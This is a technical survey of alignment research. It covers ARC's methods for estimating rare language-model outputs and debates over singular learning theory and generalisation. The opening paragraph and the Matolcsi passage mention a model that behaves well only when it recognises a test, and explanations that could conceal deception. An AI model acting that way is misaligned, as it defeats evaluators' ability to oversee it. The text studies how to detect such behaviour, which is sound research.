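ARC worries most about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests looking for such a model with an input distribution so broad that every input the model could receive in deployment has at least some small probability. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not trigger it by accident. The scheme also needs a detector that a more capable model cannot fool, which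 is a separate problem.

### Experiments on very unlikely outputs

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on small transformer language models with one, two and four layers, though the models' tables of token vectors alone contained about 25 million numbers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token first on random text of a given kind, such as Spanish words or Python code. They chose tokens whose true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs of each model, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use only about 65,000 runs.

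Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce a rare output, samples them more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. If the altered distribution makes these inputs 10,000 times more likely and the output then appears 1% of the time, the estimate is $0.01/10{,}000$, or one in a million. The correction makes the estimate right on average across many runs, but a single run can miss the relevant inputs and return zero.

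The second approach uses the presumption of independence. It records the model's final internal activity on a set of inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,000 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to contain very rare events. No theorem bounds the error, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

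Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the other approach, because training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which works only if someone can find the bad inputs. That is sometimes infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of a 256-bit cryptographic hash function, but we can immediately estimate the probability of that output as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random.

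Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same transformers. They found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and that the independence method tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

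Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, each with a stricter threshold than the last. If a tenth of the simulated internal states pass at each of eight stages, the estimate is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the independence method could do better because it tends to overestimate. People auditing for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer overestimates. The new method simulates states from a fitted model of the network's activity, so its accuracy is limited by how well that model fits.

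All these experiments examine a single output token and use inputs whose tokens are drawn independently. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the dangerous behaviours people worry about would more likely involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has since concentrated on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation at most about as long as its list of parameters, and a procedure can use that explanation to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The procedure has to reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

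*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) establishes a version of this for untrained networks. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The task is to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over Gaussian inputs.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the average output can be calculated exactly without sampling. A unit with input weights $w$ has a Gaussian total input with standard deviation $\lVert w\rVert$, and its average output is $\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt{2\pi}$. For weights 3 and 4, $\lVert w\rVert=5$ and the average output is about 1.99. The network's average output is the sum of the units' averages, each multiplied by that unit's output weight.

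Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe each layer's activity by its cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances. The higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from it. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and drops any above a chosen order $K$. As the network's width $n$ grows, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

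Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem applies to networks of fixed depth as the width grows, with polynomial activation functions and an error target that shrinks fast enough. It bounds the error averaged over random choices of weights, so it does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

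In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four (about 330,000 weights). With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

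The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that the average output became a small probability. For probabilities of around two in a million, their estimates had a relative error below 30% and took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic would almost always give an estimate of zero.

They also trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising an estimate of the loss instead of the loss measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. If the method extended to trained networks, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in any sample.

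### The difficulty with trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not yet extended its method from random networks to trained ones. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm drops them. ARC hopes to build an explanation of the network and update it at each training step, so that the algorithm can use it to determine which cumulants to keep.

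The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that estimating a network's accuracy from its weights is still hard even with a few hundred parameters. It is a collection of tiny trained networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, with only a handful of operations. For one with 32 parameters, their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its units calculate, such as the largest number so far, but could not turn this into a competitive estimate of its accuracy. The center says doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

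Language models raise a further problem because some of what they learn is fact that a network's arithmetic can't explain, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack" in English text. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi asks which regularities an explanation may take as given. If it may take some as given, it might also assume that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, and that assumption could conceal deception.

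Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely computation and to take as given only facts about the data, which should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not adopt it. The criterion is clear, but ARC has not tested it and plans to do so only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings. ARC's Jacob Hilton agrees that any realistic application must deal with this problem, and also worries that the estimates could be too noisy to capture small probabilities.

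In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of achieving the group's most ambitious goals at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

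## Does the learning coefficient explain why networks generalise?

According to singular learning theory, Bayesian learning eventually favours the solution with the lowest learning coefficient λ among those that fit the data equally well. Some readers took this to be the reason neural networks generalise. Joar Skalse argued against that explanation in November 2023, and Daniel Murfet replied. The dispute matters for alignment because Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that training may settle on a simpler rule than the intended one. To apply that warning, we need to know whether λ measures simplicity in a sense people would recognise.

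### Skalse's objection

A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually classifies new digits accurately. The same network can often fit randomly labelled images too, so it has the capacity to memorise its training data. Most functions that fit the training images would fail on new ones. Skalse concludes that networks must favour simple functions, and asks where this bias comes from.

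In singular learning theory, Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's average excess loss on new examples from the same source approaches $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $n$ is the number of training examples. Skalse objects that $\lambda$ measures how simply one particular parametrisation can express a function. The theorem therefore implies fast learning when the true function is simple for the model to express. That real problems meet this condition is a separate assumption.

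Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

Suppose the only data point is $(1,1)$. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it, and the constant is the natural guess. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged, and that the learner will therefore be biased towards the most complicated of the five.

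The learner does prefer $x^4$, mainly because of the prior and not because of λ. If every parameter is uniform between −1 and 1, the coefficient of $x^4$ is larger than 1/2 in size half the time, while the constant term is that large about once in 1,300 draws. With this one data point, $\theta_1$ always changes the prediction to first order, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. If there are five or more different inputs and each function is taken in turn as the truth, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squares, one for each coefficient. Each square contributes 1/2, however many parameters are multiplied together to form its coefficient, so λ is 5/2 in all five cases. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant.

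A model with a single parameter $a$ makes Skalse's point with λ itself. Let

$$f(x)=(1-a^3)\,w(x),$$

where $w$ is any wiggly, complicated function. At $a=0$ the model computes $w$, and the excess loss nearby is proportional to $a^6$, so $\lambda=1/6$. At $a=1$ it computes zero, and the excess loss is proportional to $(a-1)^2$, so $\lambda=1/2$. By this measure, $w$ is simpler than zero. With 1,000 examples, the theorem gives an expected excess loss of about 0.00017 if the truth is $w$ and 0.0005 if the truth is zero. The theorem is correct in both cases, but it does not favour the function that a person would call simple.

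### Two puzzles about generalisation

Murfet accepted that such models exist, but distinguished λ from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The learning coefficient measures how much additional information is needed to make an almost correct parameter setting more accurate, so it always refers to a particular model.

Murfet then distinguished two puzzles. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when classical criteria penalise every parameter. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to solving it, apart from doubts about the limit of infinite data, the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD, and some technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Murfet conceded that the theory's results were far from answering this. At the time, they covered only a few kinds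 of network, such as small tanh networks and deep linear ones. Murfet saw some progress in reducing the question to why natural data lead to solutions with a low λ, but did not know the answer to that either.

Skalse replied that the possibility of generalisation is not very mysterious to a Bayesian, who can assign prior probability to every computable model and still learn. Skalse had meant the puzzle about natural data all along. Murfet also agreed that some popular accounts of the theory had misled readers, and said its value lay in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training.

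Skalse claimed that the theory ignores how parameters map to functions. Foré objected that λ depends on that map, and that the polynomial example works by changing it. Foré is right, but Skalse's main point still holds, because the theory takes the map as an input and does not describe what a neural network's map is like.

Other participants called the polynomial pathological and gave reasons to expect low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line with kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and its position can move along the straight section without changing the function. A function with fewer visible kinks can therefore leave the weights more freedom to vary. Similarly, if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and extra ways to vary its weights.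 Kurumadani's bound for tanh networks shows that the effect of spare units can be large. Skalse agreed that the link between low λ and simplicity almost certainly holds in neural networks, but considered it an additional fact about them that the theory does not supply.

Skalse also doubted whether the most singular points dominate in practice, since that result requires an analytic loss and ReLU networks do not have one. For example, on the square where $x$ and $y$ run from −1 to 1, the analytic loss $x^2y^2$ and the non-analytic loss $\min(|x|,|y|)$ both vanish along two lines that cross at the centre. For $x^2y^2$, about 69% of the area where the loss is below $10^{-12}$ lies within 0.1 of the centre in both coordinates, and this share approaches 100% as the threshold shrinks. For $\min(|x|,|y|)$, the share stays at about 10%.

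### The map from parameters to functions

Skalse's preferred explanation comes from work by Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Ard Louis and colleagues. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) starts from the share $P(f)$ of parameter settings that produce a function $f$. If the map from parameters to functions is easy to describe, one can identify $f$ by describing the map and then using a code that gives shorter names to functions with larger shares. The name of $f$ takes about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. Since this description cannot be shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$,

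$$P(f)\;\le\;2^{-K(f)+K(\text{map})+c},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A function that takes 100 bits more to describe than the map and the constant together can have a share of at most $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$.

The other half of the explanation concerns training. Skalse reads experiments by the same group as evidence that SGD behaves roughly like drawing random networks until one fits the data. If so, SGD will usually find a function with a large share, and such a function cannot be complex. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) continues this line of work.

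However, the inequality is only an upper limit. It prevents complex functions from having large shares but does not guarantee large shares for simple ones, and it holds for polynomials as well as networks. The 2018 paper also requires the map to be nonlinear and to send many settings to the same function, and Skalse's polynomial meets both conditions. The evidence that networks are different comes from experiments, in which a function's share falls roughly exponentially as its estimated complexity rises. Skalse acknowledges that nobody has identified the exact measure of complexity behind this pattern, and suggests that for fully connected networks it may be close to the size of the smallest logic circuit for the function.

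Dmitry Vaintrob replied that this explanation is closer to singular learning theory than Skalse allows. The two accounts measure the same volume of parameters. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the share of settings that match a function to within $\varepsilon$, the volume law gives, without its logarithmic correction,

$$\log_2\frac{1}{V(\varepsilon)}\;\approx\;b+\lambda\log_2\frac1\varepsilon .$$

The left side is the number of bits the function needs, which the rival account uses at the precision training reaches. λ leaves out the constant $b$, which is part of that number. Suppose function $A$ has $b=200$ and $\lambda=10$, while $B$ has $b=100$ and $\lambda=15$. At a precision of 10 bits, $A$ needs 300 bits and $B$ needs only 250. They need the same number at a precision of 20 bits, or an error of about one in a million, and $A$ needs fewer at any higher precision. Comparing λ alone would always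 favour $A$. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob therefore recommends quantities that researchers can observe at finite size.

*My impression of singular learning theory*, a 2023 forum post, examines what the limit of perfect precision adds. It counts the parameter settings that give each function on a finite-precision computer, and recovers the same trade-off between fit and volume. In the discussion that followed, the author pointed out that developers had moved to less precise arithmetic without losing generalisation, which would be surprising if generalisation depended on the finest details of the landscape. One reply was that the full theory also predicts where in parameter space training will end. For the model $\theta_1\theta_2x$ with a target of zero, it favours the point where both parameters are zero over other points that compute the same function.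 The choice among these points matters for studying how training unfolds, but does not change which function the model has learned.

### Programs with the same outputs

Later work tries to connect λ to the structure and length of programs. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025), like Snikkers and colleagues, study Turing machines that sometimes misread their own rules. They take this setting from earlier work on inferring programs from examples and add an account of how the possible errors determine the shape of the loss. Machines with identical outputs have the same loss, so by Watanabe's formula the posterior increasingly favours those with a lower λ as data accumulate. A Bayesian learner's preference between programs can therefore depend on how they compute their answers as well as on the answers themselves.

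In the main example, a machine decides whether a string of up to two letters contains an A. Its rules can go wrong in 30 ways, which give the parameter space 30 dimensions. The loss has second-order curvature in only four independent directions. For 24 of the errors, a single occurrence never changes the answer.

Murfet and Troiani also show how error correction lowers λ. If a machine tolerates up to $C$ errors, the chance of a wrong answer depends on products of at least $C+1$ error probabilities. The loss is comparable to the square of that chance, which gives

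$$\lambda\le\frac{d}{2(C+1)}$$

when only $d$ kinds of error can occur. For the 24 harmless errors, $C=1$ and the bound is 6 instead of 12. The bound assumes that the rest of the machine is free of errors, and Murfet and Troiani make no claim that error correction lowers λ when every rule can fail.

This result ties λ to robustness more than to brevity. All the machines compared have the same number of symbols and states, so their codes are the same length. A machine with error correction may use more of its rules than one without it. Skalse asked about the choice between functions that disagree on new inputs, and comparing machines with identical outputs does not address that question.

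### Learning coefficients and compression

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make the connection to description length explicit. A sender who wants to transmit data can first send a model of the data and then the data encoded with that model. They prove that a code exists in which the total length exceeds the ideal by

$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$$

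plus a bounded term, if the model class contains the true distribution. The leading part is the cost of describing the model. But their code gives the shortest names to the distributions that occupy the most parameter volume, which they describe as simplicity "according to the model's own implicit bias". In the one-parameter example, the wiggly function $w$ would still have the cheaper description. The theorem makes λ a description length in the network's own language, and leaves open how that language relates to any other.

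Their experiments test whether λ predicts practical compression. They took saved copies of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each copy, they found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5. Within each model's training run, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 over the copies they included in the fits.

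The correlation is encouraging for the estimates of λ, because researchers can measure compressibility directly. It is weaker evidence for the theory behind them, because both quantities rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted compressibility against training steps instead of λ. The theory also fails to predict the amount of compression. Its rough formula for the bits needed per parameter is $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated rise in loss. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds. With $\lambda=500$, a billion parameters and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formula gives half a millionth of a bit per parameter, but even a choice between two values takes one bit. Other compression methods gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products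 of smaller ones, the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the results were too erratic to compare with λ.

### From programs to networks

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, comes closest to addressing Skalse's question by comparing neural networks with Solomonoff induction, an ideal and uncomputable form of Bayesian learning over all programs. Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and the paper explains how this can happen without an explicit penalty for length. Suppose every program is exactly 1,000 bits long and has equal prior probability. If 20 bits are enough to produce some behaviour, the other 980 can be anything, so $2^{980}$ programs behave identically. A behaviour that needs 30 bits has only $2^{970}$ such programs, so it is 1,024 times less likely under the prior. In this setting, behaviours with shorter programs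 are also more degenerate, because more programs produce them.

Bushnaq proves a related bound for networks. Pick any parameter setting $w^*$, and let $C$ be the number of bits needed to locate the settings whose log-probabilities match those of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ on every possible input. The matching settings have a prior share of $2^{-C}$, and each gives the observed labels at least $2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives them. Over $N$ predictions, the Bayesian learner's expected total loss in bits therefore satisfies

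$$\text{loss of learner}\;\le\;\text{loss of }w^*+C+N\varepsilon .$$

If $C=1000$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $N$ is a million, the learner's total loss is at most 2,000 bits more than that of $w^*$, or 0.002 bits per example. Unlike Watanabe's theorem, this bound doesn't require the inputs to come from one source, so it still holds if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs of animals is then given indoor ones.

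It requires the learner to see the correct label after every prediction, which a deployed network usually does not. It also doesn't limit when the extra losses occur, so all 2,000 bits could fall on the first indoor photographs. The cost $C$ requires agreement on all inputs, while the cost behind λ requires only average agreement on the training distribution. Similarly, according to a comment in *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, parameter settings that survive training can generalise in completely different ways outside the training data. Bushnaq asks whether SGLD could estimate $C$ and how much larger $C$ is than the usual cost, but has no measurements yet.

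To answer Skalse, Bushnaq would also have to show that functions with short programs have a low value of $C$ in a neural network. Bushnaq conjectures that a network can imitate a computer with limited time and memory at a fixed overhead, but expects this to fail for some architectures, probably including polynomials. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, though Bushnaq found this harder to prove than expected. A participant in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* raised a problem for any close match between networks and short programs. Neural networks struggle to learn whether an odd number of inputs in a hidden subset are switched on, although linear algebra can easily find the subset. Bushnaq replied that a failure of the local search in training does not refute the comparison. A full explanation would still have to cover what training can find as well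 as what the prior favours.

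## Does the theory hold at the size of real networks?

Watanabe's theorem holds for a network of fixed size in the limit of unlimited data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argued in 2025 that real networks never come close to this limit. Vaintrob accepts the theorem and is willing to model training as Bayesian learning, but doesn't think successful measurements of the learning coefficient λ are evidence that singularities in the loss landscape cause what researchers observe. In Vaintrob's view, the measurements do support the use of thermodynamic ideas such as free energy and susceptibility.

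### What the singular limit requires

Vaintrob sees two problems with relying on the limit. First, the number of examples needed to guarantee the prediction can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob concedes that this point alone is weak, because approximations in physics often work long before worst-case bounds guarantee that they will.

The other problem is that the theory requires the loss, averaged over all possible data, to be exactly singular. The loss $u^4$ has $\lambda=1/4$. If we add a tiny quadratic term to get $u^4+\delta u^2$, the true value of $\lambda$ becomes $1/2$, as in a regular model. Terms like this arise easily, for instance when a network approximates a polynomial with a finite number of smooth steps. Almost any small change to a singular loss removes the singularity, unless the singularity comes from an exact symmetry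 of the architecture.

An approximate singularity can still be useful. With $\delta=0.001$, the two terms are equal when each is one millionth. A posterior based on $n$ examples is mostly concentrated where the excess loss is around $1/n$, so an estimate of λ stays near $1/4$ with far fewer than a million examples and approaches $1/2$ with far more. Vaintrob therefore asks in which problems, and at what scales, some singular loss approximates the true one well enough to predict how the posterior behaves, and gives two examples where none seems to.

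### Grokking as a phase transition

Vaintrob's first example is grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, in a network that learns addition modulo a prime number $P$. Vaintrob cites a mean-field analysis of this task, apparently *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023). They add noise and weight decay to training, let the weights settle into a Boltzmann distribution, and study how that distribution changes with the noise, the amount of data or the network's width, rather than following the network through time.

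The network has $N$ hidden units. In the mean-field limit its output weights are small, so no single unit has much influence on the output, and each responds only to the network's average remaining error. The units' input weights $w$ then behave like independent draws from one distribution, $p(w)\propto e^{-S(w)}$. The function $S$ depends on the remaining error, which in turn depends on $p(w)$, so the theory solves for both together. Physicists treat a magnet the same way when they assume that each atom is affected only by the average magnetisation, which the atoms themselves produce.

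For modular addition, symmetry splits a unit's weights into waves of different frequencies that can be studied separately. Let $\Phi$ be the squared strength of one such wave, taken to be the same for both of the numbers being added. Its contribution to $S$ is

$$P\left(\Phi - g\,\Phi^2 + \frac{\gamma}{3}\,\Phi^3\right).$$

The first term comes from weight decay. The second favours waves that help reduce the error, and its strength $g$ grows as the noise falls and shrinks with the square of the remaining error. The third is an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues chose to keep the calculation simple.

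When $g$ is small, the lowest point is at $\Phi=0$, and the unit's weights fluctuate around zero without representing the task. A second minimum becomes equally low when $g^2=4\gamma/3$. For $\gamma=0.0001$, the value Rubin and colleagues used, this happens at $g\approx0.0115$, and the second minimum is at $\Phi\approx173$. A barrier separates the two minima, so a unit has to jump to the second one, as in a first-order phase transition.

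Each unit that learns a wave reduces the error, which lowers $g$ and makes the next jump less favourable, so the units do not all jump together. Instead they form a mixed phase, like droplets of water in vapour, in which some units have learned a wave and others have not. In a calculation with $N=1000$ and $P=401$, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The network's error barely changes before this range, then falls by about 30% over it.

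Vaintrob argues that, to a first approximation, each unit's weights in such a network are a random sample from a fixed distribution, and the outputs are roughly correct because the units' errors average out. The leading term of the free energy is then proportional to the number of units, with a factor that comes from an integral over the distribution of one unit's weights. No single point in parameter space determines this integral, and it need not be rational, whereas a true learning coefficient always is. Vaintrob adds that, in an idealised setting, the mean-field description holds as long as the number of examples is less than exponential in the number of units.

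The evidence for this example is less complete than Vaintrob's summary suggests. Vaintrob writes that experiments confirm the mean-field predictions, but Rubin and colleagues solved the modular addition equations numerically and found the solutions consistent with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. Their calculation uses all $P^2$ possible sums as data, so it explains how the useful features appear but not the gap between training and test accuracy. They did not estimate λ, and Vaintrob states the consequence for λ without deriving it.

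Rubin and colleagues did train networks on a different task, whose target was a linear function of a 150-dimensional input plus a weaker cubic part along the same direction. Over 200 trained networks, the measured distribution of weights agreed well with the theory before the transition, and the agreement improved as they scaled up the system. The networks began to learn the cubic part with 3,000 examples, while an infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel would need about 500,000. Mean-field theory can therefore predict some feature learning quantitatively, at least in networks with one hidden layer.

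### Factorising a matrix without a gap

Vaintrob considers the second example more damaging. The task is to find two matrices whose product equals a weight matrix from a trained network. This is a simplified model of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents a weight matrix, or a change to one, as the product of two thinner matrices. The theory's answer depends on the weight matrix's singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, which give the strengths of the independent patterns it contains. If some are exactly zero, the loss is singular and the theory makes a definite prediction.

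In real weight matrices, most singular values roughly follow a power law, $s_i=i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. None is zero, so a theorist would have to choose a cutoff and treat smaller values as zero. Leaving out pattern $i$ raises the squared error by $s_i^2$, so the pattern becomes detectable once $n$ is well above $1/s_i^2$, in units set by the noise. A cutoff after the 50th value works only if $n$ is far above $1/s_{50}^2$ and far below $1/s_{51}^2$.

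This is easy when the gap is large. If $s_{50}=0.2$ and $s_{51}=0.0002$, then $n$ can be anywhere well inside the range from 25 to 25 million. But with $\alpha=0.4$, $s_{50}$ is 0.2091 and $s_{51}$ is 0.2075, a difference of less than 1%. The range is then 22.9 to 23.2, so no value of $n$ is far from both ends. Moving the cutoff does not help, because neighbouring values are even closer further down the list. The discarded patterns are also too large as a group to neglect, since in a matrix with 1,000 singular values, the last 950 account for about 58% of the sum of squares.

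According to Vaintrob, the singular prediction fails here even for the power that describes how the free energy grows with $n$. The post leaves out most of the mathematics behind this claim. It also notes that the example could mislead if the values that depart from the power law matter most, or if factorising one matrix while the rest of the network stays fixed is a poor model of learning.

### A network that learns zero

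In a later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob examines a network that has an exact singularity. The network has one input, 128 tanh hidden units and 256 weights, and must output zero for every input. Its loss is a sum of squares, one for each Hermite mode in a series of increasingly wiggly patterns. Only odd modes occur, and for typical weights the square for mode $k$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-\pi\sqrt{k}}$. A mode affects the estimate of λ only when the number of examples, $n$, is large enough for it to be detectable. With a million examples, only about ten modes matter, and each adds at most $1/2$, so the estimate cannot be much above 5.

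Kurumadani's results on tanh networks put the true coefficient below 6. An estimate that high would require only about a dozen visible modes and a few million examples. Vaintrob originally gave the coefficient as 64, which by the same reasoning would require 128 modes and more than $10^{21}$ examples. In the discussion of *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a reader pointed out that the coefficient is much lower, and Vaintrob replied that Watanabe had written to say the same.

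Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the basic problem remains. Calculations for wider networks support this: with 10,000 hidden units, λ is 50 and the minimum number of examples is again around $10^{19}$. The reader replied that the argument depends on λ growing with width, which does not happen in a comparable two-layer linear network. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. The size of the problem therefore depends on the activation function as well as the number of parameters.

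In this example, the finite-data estimate is lower than the singular value, so the network generalises better than the limiting formula implies. A theory based only on curvature would also fail, because the curvature at the singular point is exactly zero.

### A test on a billion-parameter model

The disagreement leads to a measurable prediction. Suppose the loss near a solution is quadratic, with curvature $\mu_i$ in direction $i$. The standard estimate of λ is then

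$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{t\mu_i}{1+t\mu_i},$$

where $t$ is the inverse temperature divided by the strength of the spring that holds the parameters near the solution. A direction adds almost $1/2$ if its curvature is well above $1/t$ and almost nothing if it is well below. If ten directions have curvature 1 and all the others are nearly flat, the estimate stays close to 5 as $t$ rises from 100 to a million. If the curvatures are $1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16$ and so on, the estimate is about 8 at $t=100$ and 78 at $t=10{,}000$, and it keeps rising. A stable learning coefficient shows up as a plateau, and Vaintrob expects real networks not to have one.

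Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured this in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They studied its 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers) at 154 points in training. The model's task was to close nested brackets of four types. They first identified a circuit of 26 components using interventions alone. When they removed the circuit's record of which brackets were still open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size left it at about 60%.

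Ji and colleagues then calculated the curvatures for each component. The estimate had no plateau. Between $t=10^4$ and $t=10^6$ it grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in $t$, and it was still growing at $10^8$. The curvatures range continuously from large to small, much like the singular values in Vaintrob's matrix example.

They also checked how much the loss departs from a quadratic in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. At $t=10^4$, the correction for this departure was typically 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate in that region is therefore essentially a count of curved directions at a chosen resolution, and singular behaviour such as the flat bottom of $u^4$ contributes almost nothing.

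Standard SGLD sampling does not stay in this region. It moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the spring was strong enough to prevent this, the loss no longer affected the result. Ji and colleagues found that the SGLD estimates reflected how the loss rises far from the solution, a trend that many components shared. Most published estimates for language models rely on SGLD, so this casts doubt on whether they are local, although they may still be useful for tracking training.

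Ji and colleagues also tested whether changes in a component's total curvature track changes in its causal effect, measured by how much the model's predictions shift when the component's output is set to zero. After they adjusted for overall loss, weight size and training step, the median correlation was 0.51. It was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect across the model. Total curvature therefore indicates when the model is changing but is much less useful for identifying which component is responsible.

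The count of curved directions is more specific to each component. At $t=10^6$, changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own effect and 0.13 with the model-wide trend. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's effect grows mainly along directions that the data already constrain. For example, if an output depends on one parameter multiplied by a scale $s$, λ stays at $1/2$ for any nonzero $s$, while the effect of removing that output grows as $s^2$.

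At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated λ correlated at 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for natural text, so the components may have had different roles there. The drop still makes it risky to apply conclusions from an artificial task to ordinary use.

Vaintrob predicted that the plateau would be missing, and this result is the most direct evidence so far on the question at this scale. It comes from one model and one synthetic task, with one component varied at a time. For the largest values of $t$, Ji and colleagues used the quadratic formula instead of sampling. Their results also do not show that mean-field theory describes Pythia-1B. They present their work as establishing a correspondence between singular learning theory and circuits, not as a refutation.

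### What the defenders can keep

Murfet thinks whether the infinite-data limit is useful is a question for experiments, and he points to small models in which the free energy formula worked with relatively few examples. The deep linear benchmark, where the answers are known, also supports the estimator. But its singularities are exact by construction, so it does not test networks that lack a gap.

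Another reply came from a participant in the discussion of *Learning zero*, who suggested that Chen and Murfet's result on weak patterns in the data covers Vaintrob's case. Vaintrob admires Chen and Murfet's paper but thinks it addresses a different issue, because it simplifies the training signal and then studies the geometry of the resulting landscape.

Much of the experimental work does not depend on the answer to this question. The formula that equates a susceptibility with a covariance holds for any number of examples, with or without singularities. An estimate of λ at one temperature still measures how quickly the volume of good parameters shrinks at that scale. Vaintrob praises several of these results, including the susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues, and objects only to explaining them with singularities. Vaintrob also expects singularities to matter in small parts of a model,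 such as the few waves a network uses for modular addition, once theorists have accounted for the effects of the model's size.

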